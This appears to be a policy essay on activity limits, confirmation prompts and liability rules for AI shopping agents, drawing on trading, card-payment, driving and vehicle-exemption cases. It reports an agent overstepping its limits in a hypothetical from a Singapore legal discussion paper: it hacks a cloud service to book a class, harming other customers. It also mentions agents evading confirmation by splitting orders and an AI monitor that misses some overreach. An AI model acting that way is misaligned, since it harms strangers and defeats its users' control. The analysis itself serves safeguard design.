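Grouping purchases can reduce the number of prompts. Ten $40 purchases each fall below a $200 threshold, but reviewing them together at a cost of 50 cents avoids $1 of expected loss if the user catches half of the errors. The saving disappears if people skim a long list. A threshold should also count related purchases together, or an agent could avoid confirmation by splitting a $400 order into ten parts.

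Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied how to space checks during a long task. Their model weighs the time a check takes against the time needed to find an error later and redo the work that followed it. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred checks at intervals to a single check at the end, and checking at intervals cut task time by 13.54%. The test did not include a check at every step, but a participant in an earlier interview said of that idea, "I'd rather do it myself." The model suits work that an agent can redo, such as filling in a spreadsheet. It is less useful for payments, because a user who finds the error afterwards may not get the money back.

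Under a delay with a right to cancel, the agent announces its plan, waits, and goes ahead unless the user objects. Fowler saw the card alert within minutes, so an hour's delay would probably have saved the $31. A delay takes a busy user almost no effort, but it protects only people who read their notifications, and it is no use for a fare that may be gone in ten minutes. None of the experiments described here tested such a delay.

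Thresholds can also depend on whether the user can undo the action. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, so an agent that asked only about those would ask once in about 125 actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly suggests a log and a later check for low-risk steps, and a preview or explicit approval for serious ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists flagging irreversible actions and reviewing plans among the alternatives to approving each action. But an action the user can undo may still leave a stranger with a loss. If a user cancels a restaurant booking, for example, the restaurant may still have an empty table that evening.

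Users do not seem to write good rules of this kind for themselves. In another part of Yan's experiment, 35 people set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent then asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people who had set no rules. Platforms probably have to choose sensible thresholds for users.

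The most promising alternative is to let software check actions first. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a second AI model reviews risky actions and blocks those it considers dangerous or unauthorised. It blocked 89% of the commands that Anthropic had used to test people. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in ordinary work. Anthropic warns that automatic mode does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

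Suppose a shopping platform had a checker with those error rates and sent every action it flagged to the user. If one action in 200 is wrong, the checker would flag about eight actions in 1,000, and roughly half of those would be real errors. The chance that an action sent to the user is wrong, p, would then be 51% instead of 0.5%, so a 50-cent check that catches half of errors would be worthwhile for any loss above about $2. If the user caught only a tenth of errors, the threshold would be about $10. The checker's error rates come from programming, and it might do worse at spotting a false accusation or the wrong weekend.

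Such a system would make confirmation a much better form of care, but confirmation would no longer limit activity. A user who sees eight prompts in 1,000 actions is barely slowed down, and would delegate nearly as many tasks as with no confirmation rule.

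## What activity limits have done in trading, card payments, driving and vehicle testing

Shopping agents are too new for anyone to know what effects limits on them have over several years. But regulators have limited share-trading software, contactless cards, new drivers and cars without steering wheels, and some of these limits are decades old. The evidence on them ranges from single accidents to reviews of dozens of studies.

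### Trading software

Software that trades shares is a close relative of an agent with a wallet, since it commits its owner's money faster than anyone can watch. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule for brokers whose systems send orders to an exchange. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker must have controls reasonably designed to reject:

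- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit
- orders of an unreasonable price or size, either singly or over a short period
- orders that look like duplicates

The broker must manage the financial controls itself, so customers cannot raise their own limits. Its chief executive must certify the controls every year. The SEC does not set the limits. Its staff said in 2014 that choosing a threshold takes "reasonable business judgment", according to Mondaq.

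Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, broke the rule in 2012 and lost more than $460 million. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones. The router also contained Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop the small orders once they had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 a technician installing new code missed one of the router's eight servers. On 1 August, customers' orders activated Power Peg on that server, and it kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million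 trades.

The counter was an activity limit, and a test of the kind suggested in *Bounded Loops* could have exposed the defect.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed the limit within a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Staff relied on a screen that lagged when trading was heavy and did not display the limits. While trying to fix the fault, they removed the new code from the other seven servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

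Knight mostly lost its own money, so it had a strong reason to want a limit that worked. The theory that people set limits to protect themselves should therefore allow that they may not test them. Knight's trades also changed the prices other investors got, some for the worse and some for the better. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of the trades and the price moved by more than 10%.

Merrill Lynch had order limits in place, but they were far too high. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a limit of 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. Merrill caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014, including a 99% fall in one company's shares. After the SEC began to investigate, the firm cut limits from as high as 25 million shares to 50,000. Other investors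 bear part of the cost of a brief crash, which may be why Merrill had not lowered the limits sooner.

A mistake at Citigroup lets us compare hard limits directly with confirmation. On 2 May 2022 a trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. According to the Bank of England, the trader had clicked past a pop-up with 711 alerts, only the first 18 lines of which were visible without scrolling. The automatic blocks stopped more than half of the order, while the warnings the trader could override stopped none of it. A block on the order's total value would have stopped all of it, but Citigroup didn't have one.

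These are all enforcement cases, so they show how limits fail but not how often they succeed. When a broker's software rejects a mistaken order, nobody loses money and the order rarely makes the news. A fair test of the rule would compare the number of mistaken orders that reached the market before and after 2011.

The causes of failure should still apply fairly well to agents. *Market Access Rule*, from the American broker regulator FINRA, lists faults that FINRA's examiners have found, most of which could occur in an agent's wallet. Some firms raise a limit for a day and don't make sure it goes back down. Others exempt whole types of order, or run several separate controls without considering the total. The total is harder to control for agents because an agent acts through several companies, while a broker's orders all pass through its own systems.

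### Contactless cards

Until March 2026, British rules let people pay up to £100 at a time by tapping a card, without entering a PIN. Banks also had to require a PIN after a run of taps, and could set the limit at either £300 in total or five taps in a row. The count restarted whenever the customer entered the PIN. A thief who did not know the PIN could therefore spend at most £300 under the first limit, or £500 under the second.

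An agent's wallet could work the same way. If the user had to approve any purchase that would bring spending since the last approval above $300, an agent buying $40 kettles would ask before buying the eighth. The user would get far fewer requests than if they had to approve every purchase, and small errors could not add up indefinitely.

The limit for a single contactless payment rose from £30 to £45 in April 2020, during the pandemic, and to £100 in 2021. Shortly before the 2021 increase, fraud cost 2.5p for every £100 spent by contactless, according to *Contactless payment limit hike*, an article from ICAEW, the accountants' professional body. By 2025 the figure was 1.3p, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade association.

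The fraud rate roughly halved, but the amount stolen rose. The FCA's *Contactless Payment Limits* (2025) puts contactless fraud at £41.5 million in 2023, up 19% on the year before, which implies about £35 million in 2022. Computer Weekly reports that it reached £46.8 million in 2025.

A higher limit can lower the fraud rate without making anyone safer. Suppose customers tap for £100 million of purchases a year and thieves take £25,000, or 2.5p per £100. The limit then rises, and honest customers tap for another £150 million of purchases that used to need a PIN. If thieves now take £32,500, the rate falls to 1.3p although fraud has risen by 30%. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how much time it saved, which the fraud rate does not measure. Fraud detection also improved over these years and more people began paying by phone, so the limit cannot explain all of any rise or fall in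 the rate. The 2020 increase is even harder to assess because shopping habits changed so much that spring.

Similarly, a platform that raised its agents' spending limits could truthfully report fewer errors per $100 while the agents did more total harm.

In 2025 the FCA considered raising the contactless limit to £200 or more, with one option allowing £2,000 of taps between PINs. It then decided to abolish the legal limits. Since 19 March 2026, banks have been able to set their own limits, as long as they skip the PIN only for payments they reasonably consider low-risk. Of the members of the public who responded to the consultation, 84% opposed the plan, according to the FCA's *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025). UK Finance, which represents banks, said its members thought £100 was still appropriate and that a higher limit would bring little economic benefit and much more risk of fraud.

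The FCA expected most banks to keep their existing limits for the time being, so it did not estimate how much fraud the change would cause. The £46.8 million figure is for the year before the change, so it can't be used to check that expectation.

The FCA had a good reason to trust banks to set their own limits, because banks must still refund customers for most unauthorised payments. A bank that sets its limit too high therefore pays for much of the resulting fraud. The FCA's decision supports letting agent platforms choose their own limits only where they would have to pay for the harm.

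Most large British banks also let customers set a personal limit, and many respondents to the FCA wanted that choice. But the banks reported that fewer than 1% of customers who can change their limit do so. If users of agents behave similarly, nearly everyone will keep the default limit in a wallet such as Circle's.

### New drivers

Graduated licensing lifts limits on new drivers in stages. Learners drive only with a fully licensed driver beside them. They then get an intermediate licence, which lets them drive alone but restricts driving at night and with young passengers. A full licence removes these restrictions. New Zealand introduced the first full scheme in 1987, according to *Pathways linking car transport for young adults and the public health*, and most American states now have one.

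*Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents* pooled five studies and found that graduated licensing reduced road accidents by 19% (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%). It rated this evidence as low quality, partly because three of the studies only compared accidents before and after a change in the law. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, an overview of earlier reviews, cites a 1999 review of seven studies that found no reduction in crashes and a 2011 review of 34 studies that found teenagers crashed less. Neither review included a randomised trial.

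Before-and-after studies are weak evidence because crashes may be falling anyway. *Description of Various Factors Contributing to Traffic Accidents in Youth* describes a study by Kaafarani and colleagues that addressed this by comparing age groups. After a 2007 law, crashes fell 37% among drivers aged 16 and 17, 25% among those aged 18 to 20, and 15% among those aged 25 to 29. If crashes among the youngest drivers would have fallen 15% without the law, the law reduced them by about 26% from that lower level.

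None of these figures separates less driving from safer driving. The number of crashes equals miles driven multiplied by crashes per mile, which correspond roughly to z and p in Shavell's model. A 19% fall could mean that teenagers drove 19% fewer miles, that they had 19% fewer crashes per mile, or that both fell by 10%, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

*Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions*, a study of Queensland's scheme, adjusts for the number of licences and still finds that crashes fell more among new drivers than among others. The scheme therefore did more than reduce the number of young people with licences. But the adjustment cannot show whether each licence holder drove fewer miles or had fewer crashes per mile.

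Restrictions on when people drive can also reduce crashes without reducing total mileage. Suppose a teenager drives 90 miles by day and 10 at night, and a night mile is three times as dangerous as a day mile. Moving the night trips to daytime cuts the risk of a crash by 17%, and cancelling them cuts it by 25%. In this example, moving the trips gives most of the benefit of cancelling them. In this respect, graduated licensing is a scope restriction, like a rule that an agent may shop but not post in public.

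Teenagers may still make some of the cancelled trips by other means. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2016), in *The association between graduated driver licensing laws and travel behaviors among adolescents*, note that teenagers who cannot drive might travel with their parents or by bus, which may be safer, or walk or cycle, which may be more dangerous. A count of crashes involving young drivers would miss a teenager who was hit while cycling home. Similarly, a count of one agent's errors would miss the errors of an unsupervised agent that the user had switched to.

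Staged limits like those for new drivers are appealing for agents, and AWS already suggests starting with a small budget. But new drivers become more skilled and mature while the restrictions apply, whereas an agent may be no better after a thousand purchases than after one. The user can still learn more about the agent from its record. However, a developer can replace the underlying model overnight, and the old record may then be a poor guide to how the agent will behave.

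### Vehicles without steering wheels

American car safety standards assume a human driver. A manufacturer that wants to leave out the steering wheel or brake pedal can ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for an exemption. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) explains that an exemption lasts two or three years and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. The manufacturer must show that the vehicles are as safe as ones that meet the standards and that the exemption is in the public interest.

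A small fleet limits the damage done before people discover that the evidence of safety is wrong, though the cap seems unnecessary if the vehicles really are as safe as the evidence suggests. Suppose a developer releases a version of the kettle agent that makes an error in 2% of tasks, and users don't check its work. If each user delegates 70 tasks a month, releasing it to 2,500 users causes $1.4 million of expected harm a month, and releasing it to a million users causes $560 million. If every copy of the agent shared a fault, a limit on the number of users would contain the harm better than a cap on each user would.

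There is little evidence on whether the vehicle cap has prevented any crashes. General Motors applied in 2018 to deploy up to 2,500 cars without steering wheels or brake pedals and withdrew in 2020, then applied again in 2022 and withdrew again, according to Claims Journal's *US Agency Streamlining Self-Driving Car Exemption Reviews* (2025). Ford applied in 2021 and withdrew in 2023. Neither company got far enough with those applications for the cap to restrict it.

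The cap also applies to the vehicle's design, not to self-driving itself. A company can put any number of fully self-driving cars on the road without NHTSA's approval if they have the required human controls. One of General Motors' Cruise robotaxis seriously injured a pedestrian. The cap would not have limited that fleet, because the company had no exemption for cars without those controls.

In 2025 NHTSA announced a faster exemption process, agreeing with critics that the process had taken years, but left the cap at 2,500 vehicles. PolicyRisk's *Self-Driving Cars Get Special Pass from Safety Rules* (2026) reports that Zoox, a robotaxi company, applied in August 2025 for a two-year exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year. A U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), would revise NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles, but the law firm Baker Donelson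 described congressional efforts in this area as apparently stalled.

The cap may become irrelevant even if no one raises it. NHTSA is rewriting the safety standards, including those on sun visors and warning labels, and says individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it has finished. If a vehicle without a steering wheel meets the new standards, its manufacturer can sell as many as it likes. A cap on agents that lack a required safeguard, such as purchase approval, could also become irrelevant if a regulator dropped the requirement.

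### Which limits reduced harm, and how they were relaxed

Graduated licensing has the best evidence of reducing harm, and it targets the most dangerous driving. The Citigroup case supports automatic blocks on large orders, though it concerns a single mistake. The vehicle cap may mostly have shifted activity, since a developer that wants a large self-driving fleet can avoid the cap by keeping the steering wheels. Limits on contactless payments may shift some theft too. Criminals used stolen card details to take £423.5 million through remote purchases in 2025, about nine times what they took through contactless payments, but nobody has shown that tighter contactless limits push thieves online.

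The loosening of contactless payment limits has been like the gradual loosening that supporters of a ban on autonomous agents fear. In six years the limit went from £30 to £45, then to £100, and then to whatever a bank chooses. Low fraud rates made this easier to defend, but the FCA also cited inflation, and it reviewed the limits after the Prime Minister asked regulators to support economic growth. The FCA will keep collecting fraud data and says it will act if fraud rises, so the decision is at least reversible.

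Under graduated licensing, each driver earns more freedom by meeting conditions that the law set beforehand. Nobody has to lobby for an increase, and one driver's progress does not loosen the rules for the next. A platform could do the same by promising to raise an agent's limit after it completes a set number of tasks without an error.

That number would have to be fairly large. An agent that makes an error in one task out of 100 has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without one, so a clean record over 300 tasks is good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. A user who delegates 70 tasks a month would need more than four months to reach 300. Even an agent that makes one error in 200 tasks would fail this 300-task test more than three-quarters of the time. A platform could reach a better decision much sooner by combining records from many users of the same agent, and it could restart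 the count whenever the developer changed the model.

The record would also have to include harm to strangers. Banks learn about contactless fraud because customers report it to get their money back, and the police record serious crashes. A business that loses orders because of a false accusation may not know that an agent wrote it, and the platform would then count the agent's task as a success.

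## Who pays when an agent stays within its limits and still gets it wrong

A $5,000 limit caps what an agent can spend, but it does not determine who bears the loss if the agent spends the money badly. In Wagman's family holiday example, the agent stays within the budget but books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend. Wagman names five parties who might bear the loss, and no rule currently determines which of them should: a user who gave an ambiguous instruction, a developer whose model misread it, a seller whose own agent extracted worse terms, a platform that ranked the options, and the company that processed the payment.

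Who pays depends largely on what went wrong. An agent might exceed its limit by spending $6,000 on the holiday. It might stay within the limit but go against the instruction, as it did when it got the weekend wrong. Or it might harm a third party, like the trader in the kettle example, who never agreed to any limit.

### The $50 and $500 rules

American law protects people from payments they did not authorise. Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. According to eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, how much a customer can lose after somebody steals a card or PIN depends on how soon they tell the bank.

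| When the customer tells the bank | The most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the theft | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows the theft | $500 |
| After those 60 days | Up to $500, plus everything taken between the 60th day and the report |

To charge more than $50, the bank must show that an earlier report would have prevented the later losses. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) gives the example of a customer who learns on Monday that their card was stolen but doesn't report it until Friday. If the thief spends $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, the customer owes $500. If the thief spends $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, the customer owes $150, because no more than $50 of Tuesday's loss counts.

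A bank cannot charge the customer anything for unauthorised payments unless it explained these rules beforehand. It also cannot charge more because the customer was careless, even if they wrote the PIN on the card. Benton adds that card networks usually reduce a customer's liability for unauthorised debit payments to zero. Regulation Z, the equivalent for credit cards, caps liability at $50 and has no higher tiers.

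All of this protection depends on the payment being unauthorised. BankersOnline's *Part 1005* defines an unauthorised payment as one that someone other than the customer initiated "without actual authority" and from which the customer received no benefit. The definition excludes payments by anyone the customer gave the card or login to, until the customer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. In an official comment, the American consumer finance regulator, CFPB (2016), applies the exclusion to a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the customer allowed, which leaves the customer "fully liable".

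It is unclear how these words apply to software. Under Regulation E, a "person" is a human being or an organisation (CFPB, *§ 1005.2 Definitions*), so an AI agent is not one. If the agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit described Perplexity's assistant under a different statute, the customer arguably initiated the payment. If the company running the agent initiated it, the comment about co-workers seems to apply, because the customer had given that company access. The customer probably pays on either reading. Someone who receives a kettle or a trip has also had some benefit, even if it was not what they wanted.

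The comment about co-workers matters for limits because it covers people who spend more than they were authorized to. If a user tells an agent to spend no more than $100 and it spends $900, the user may have no claim against the bank for the other $800. A limit that the bank or card network enforces avoids this dispute because a payment over the limit fails.

Regulation Z gives cardholders no more protection on the question of authority. It treats the use of a card as authorised even if the user had only apparent authority, meaning that the cardholder's conduct made others reasonably believe the user had permission. Credit card customers can also dispute a billing error, which includes a charge for goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed. That would help if the kettle never arrived, but not in Wagman's example, where the airline delivered the flights that the agent booked.

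### What the banks' new terms add

In autumn 2026, several large American banks said that customers would be responsible for their AI agents' mistakes. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, lists Citi, PNC, Citizens, JPMorgan and Bank of America. Wells Fargo has also changed its terms, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). Citi's terms make customers responsible even for what hackers do after breaking into an outside agent.

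For ordinary mistakes, these terms add little to Regulation E, since the customer probably had to pay anyway. But if a criminal steals a customer's login from an agent's developer, the criminal's payments may well be unauthorised, because the customer gave the login only to the developer. Benton explains that a bank cannot increase a customer's liability by contract, so its terms cannot make the customer pay more for unauthorised payments than Regulation E allows. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

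Citi exempts customers who use its own agents from this added liability. One justification is that Citi can test and correct its own software but not another company's. The exemption also gives customers a reason to choose Citi's agent even if a competing agent is safer.

Uncertainty about who pays can lead to a ban. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America said in October it would restrict agents' access to deposits until it had worked out who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorises. A clear rule might therefore lead banks to give more agents access, even if the banks had to pay for some errors.

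### When the shop pays

A customer who cannot get money back from the bank may still get it from the shop. In a chargeback, the customer disputes a card payment, and the bank that issued the card takes the money back from the shop's bank, which takes it from the shop. The shop can contest this with evidence, such as proof of delivery.

The Merchant Risk Council, a trade body, expects agents to cause many more chargebacks by ordering the wrong size or misreading what people like. Some customers may also blame the agent for a purchase they simply regret. Mike Lozanoff, JPMorgan Chase's global head of merchant services, told Payments Dive that the rules for when an agent buys something nobody asked for "are not fully formed yet".

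Chargebacks are a poor solution when the shop did nothing wrong. The shop usually cannot tell that the user wanted a different weekend, so making it pay prevents few errors and gives users less reason to limit their agents. In the version of the kettle example where mistaken purchases cost the user $1 a task, the user delegates 80 tasks, although 60 would be best once harm to strangers is counted. If chargebacks moved that dollar to shops, the user would delegate 90, and the waste would rise from $20 to $45 a month. Shops would presumably recover some of the cost by raising prices for everyone, including people who never use agents.

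A right to cancel can also protect buyers from an agent's mistakes. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's infocomm regulator, gives the example of a company whose agents buy goods but whose staff review the purchases only once a week. The company could negotiate a right to reverse any purchase within the week. A seller could charge more for orders with that right, so the buyers who need it would pay for it, rather than all buyers. Airlines already do something similar with refundable fares, and an agent that is unsure of the travel date could buy one.

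### Contracts that no human has read

In most of the United States, a contract can bind users even if only software agreed to it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that almost every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that can start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what the programs were doing or read the terms.

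Section 10 of the Act lets a person cancel a transaction after making a mistake with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake. The person must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions about returning what they received, and not have benefited from it. This protects a shopper who types 22 instead of 2 when ordering kettles from a website that takes the order without showing a summary.

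Section 10 is a poor fit for the holiday booking because it refers to an error by an individual, and here the user's own software chose the wrong weekend. The airline's website probably also showed a summary of the booking, which the agent clicked through. A confirmation page that would protect a human shopper may therefore weaken the legal position of someone whose agent ignores it.

The Act leaves errors that section 10 does not cover to other law, including the ordinary law of mistake. The Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2*, discussed by IMDA, shows that this law can be hard to rely on when programs trade with each other. A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading firm's program to sell at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange argued that the trades were a mistake and should not stand. Most of the judges considered what the firm's programmer knew when writing the program, and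 the trades stood because the programmer had not known of any mistake. One judge disagreed and would have asked whether any reasonable trader who saw the trades would have recognised a serious error.

It is unclear whether courts would apply the majority's approach to AI agents, which make choices that no programmer considered. The answer may not matter for Wagman's holidaymaker, because a flight booked for the wrong weekend looks much like any other booking, whereas a price 250 times too high is obviously a mistake.

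### Harm to people outside the contract

IMDA based its paper on discussions among more than 20 lawyers from government, universities, private practice and industry. They tested the law on the invented case of Alice, who sets a payment limit on the card her agent uses and tells the agent to ask before doing anything sensitive. She tells it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The agent needs her details, but the cloud service that stores them is down for maintenance. It reasons that Alice is asleep and the class may soon be full, so it hacks the service. The attack causes further downtime and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers have their identities stolen.

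Alice's card limit did not protect these people because the agent harmed them without spending money. They also generally cannot enforce her contract with the company that sold her the agent, because they are not parties to it. Under that company's terms, users are responsible for whatever the agent does.

The victims could sue for negligence, but they would have to show that Alice or one of the companies owed them a duty of care, which is difficult when almost anyone on the internet could be a victim. They would also have to show that somebody was careless. The lawyers suggested judging Alice by what a reasonable non-technical user would do, and doubted that such a user should have to watch a general-purpose agent constantly.

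The victims must also show that the harm was foreseeable, and the lawyers disagreed about whether it was. Some pointed out that courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not how it came about, so a company that runs a trading agent should expect that the agent might lose somebody money, even if nobody expected it to steal. Others thought that hacking was too far removed from what a personal assistant does to be foreseeable. Another suggestion was that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who builds or uses one has accepted that risk.

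Most of the group thought existing law could handle many cases involving agents, though victims would struggle to prove which company's software was at fault. Some considered this an ordinary problem of evidence, while others thought AI makes it far worse, because even an expert with access to the system may be unable to explain what went wrong. If everyone took reasonable care and the agent hacked the service anyway, the victims bear the loss under negligence law.

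The lawyers also disagreed about strict liability. Supporters argued that it would compensate victims without a long dispute about fault. Opponents feared that companies would face unlimited claims and users who owed nothing would become careless. As a compromise, the group considered limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or to products sold to consumers, capping the amount, or covering only victims closely connected to the agent's action. One company could also pay the victims first and then recover money from the others. The paper recommends none of these options.

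### Proposals in Washington

*Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) explains that Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, would require consumers' agents to keep records and to act only under limited, revocable authority. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The bill's records could help a user prove that an agent went beyond its instructions. Even with that proof, the user may not get the money back, because under Regulation E a customer is liable when someone they gave permission to exceeds it. A user who revokes permission in the agent's settings also stays liable until the bank has notice, and changing the settings may not notify the bank. It would help if the bill also required developers to tell the bank whenever a user revokes permission.

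Lawyers and payment companies are also debating who should pay. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The attorney was speaking at the November conference of The Clearing House, an American payments company. The panel also considered how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated. A bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the user allowed, so it cannot easily tell whether the agent exceeded its instructions or the customer changed their mind.

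### Letting limits decide who pays

The law could tie liability to the limits. A platform that failed to enforce a limit would pay for whatever went over it. A user who set reasonable limits would owe nothing beyond them, and the developer or platform would cover the rest.

This works well when an agent exceeds its limit. If the holiday costs $6,000, the user pays $5,000 and the platform pays $1,000. The platform can easily prevent the overrun, and its records show whether it did. At present, users can lose money when a platform enforces a limit late. OpenAI, for example, deducts any overrun on a developer's prepaid balance from the next payment.

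The rule doesn't cover the wrong-weekend booking, because the whole loss is within the $5,000 limit. Wagman suggests asking who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The user could have checked the dates in seconds, but only if the agent had shown them before booking, and the developer decides whether it does. A sensible rule might make the developer pay if the agent bought non-refundable flights without asking, and the user pay if they approved the wrong dates. This would give developers a reason to set good confirmation thresholds and users a reason to read confirmation requests.

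Applying this test to every dispute over a small purchase would cost too much. The card industry used a simpler rule when it introduced chip cards. Wagman explains that whichever party had not adopted the chip bore certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave banks and shops a strong reason to adopt it. It was easy to check who had the technology, so nobody had to investigate who had been careless.

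A similar rule for agents could make a shop pay if it sold something without checking the user's signed mandate. In Luitel's example, the shop would bear the cost of the shirt that the user had told the agent not to buy. Shops would then have a reason to refuse sales that break a user's instructions. However, if the mandate says only "$5,000 for a family holiday", a shop could check it as required and still sell the agent a booking for the wrong weekend. The chip rule also divided losses among companies that had all agreed to the card networks' terms, whereas a trader whom an agent falsely accuses has no such agreement.

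Rachum-Twaig (2020), in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, proposes safe harbours that could apply to harm to strangers. A safe harbour shields people from some form of liability if they take certain precautions. Rachum-Twaig's examples are monitoring a robot, building in an emergency brake, and continuing to support and repair its software. A company that failed to take these precautions would be liable. If it did take them, victims could still sue, but only under ordinary accident law, which usually means proving negligence.

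An enforced limit is a kind of emergency brake, so it would fit on this list. In Alice's case, though, a card limit would be the wrong kind of limit. A safe harbour that accepted any limit would protect users who capped their agents' spending but left the agents free to contact, accuse or hack strangers. To count as reasonable, the limits would have to cover the actions that can hurt other people.

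### How much a capped liability achieves

The proposed rule caps what a user pays, which could make users careless. Suppose the user in the kettle example pays part of the stranger's $400 loss whenever an error occurs, and the platform pays the rest and recovers it through a flat fee.

| The most the user pays per error | Does the user look? | Tasks per month | Net welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | No | 90 | −$225 |
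| $100 | Yes | 85 | $233.75 |
| $200 | Yes | 80 | $240 |
| $400 | Yes | 70 | $245 |

The user takes the quick look only if an error would cost them more than about $67. With a $50 cap like Regulation E's, they skip it, and the result is almost as bad as with no liability. A $100 cap gives nearly the same result as full liability, although the user pays only a quarter of the loss. In this example, a cap on liability does little harm as long as it is high enough to keep the user checking.

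The numbers depend on the invented error rates and leave out what the platform might do. A platform that paid $350 of every $400 loss would have a strong reason to improve the agent or check its work. The $50 rule for stolen cards may work for this reason, since banks can detect fraud better than most customers. For agents, the right cap depends on whether the user or the platform can better catch errors.

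### Whether a safe harbour brings back excessive activity

A safe harbour that protects every user who takes care has the same weakness as the negligence rule, because it doesn't limit how much they delegate. The careful user in the kettle example owes nothing and delegates 90 tasks instead of 70. Rachum-Twaig's precautions would not change this, because monitoring, brakes and repairs are all forms of care. A company could take all of these precautions and still run far too many robots.

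A limit on quantity can solve the problem if it is part of the safe harbour. Suppose a user who takes the quick look owes nothing for errors in the first 50 tasks of the month but pays for all the harm from later ones. The fifty-first task costs the user $3, including expected damages, and is worth almost $5, so the user continues. The user stops at 70, where another task is worth only $3. The table compares this safe harbour with a fixed cap that forbids any further tasks.

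| Tasks in the safe harbour, or under the cap | Tasks delegated with the safe harbour | Net welfare with the safe harbour | Net welfare with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70 | $245 | $225 |
| 70 | 70 | $245 | $245 |
| 80 | 80 | $240 | $240 |
| 90 or more | 90 | $225 | $225 |

A safe harbour with too low a limit does no harm in this model, whereas a cap that is too low stops useful tasks. A legislature that does not know the best limit for a safe harbour could therefore choose a low one. A low limit also helps when users differ. The lighter user from earlier should delegate 20 tasks, but would delegate 40 if the first 50 were exempt from liability. If only the first 20 were exempt, both users would delegate the right number.

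Each user's twenty exempt tasks cause $40 of expected harm a month, which strangers bear unless the platform compensates them. If it does, it could add the cost to a flat fee without changing how many tasks the heavier user delegates, but the lighter user might decide not to subscribe.

This advantage over a cap also depends on whether victims can recover their losses. If only one victim in ten recovers them, a strictly liable user stops looking and delegates 92 tasks. The safe harbour cannot prevent this, whereas a fixed cap would still stop the user at 50. Users could also get around the safe harbour by spreading tasks across platforms. With 50 exempt tasks on each of two services, the careful user would go back to delegating 90. To prevent this, platforms would have to share their task counts, or the exemption would have to apply per user rather than per account.
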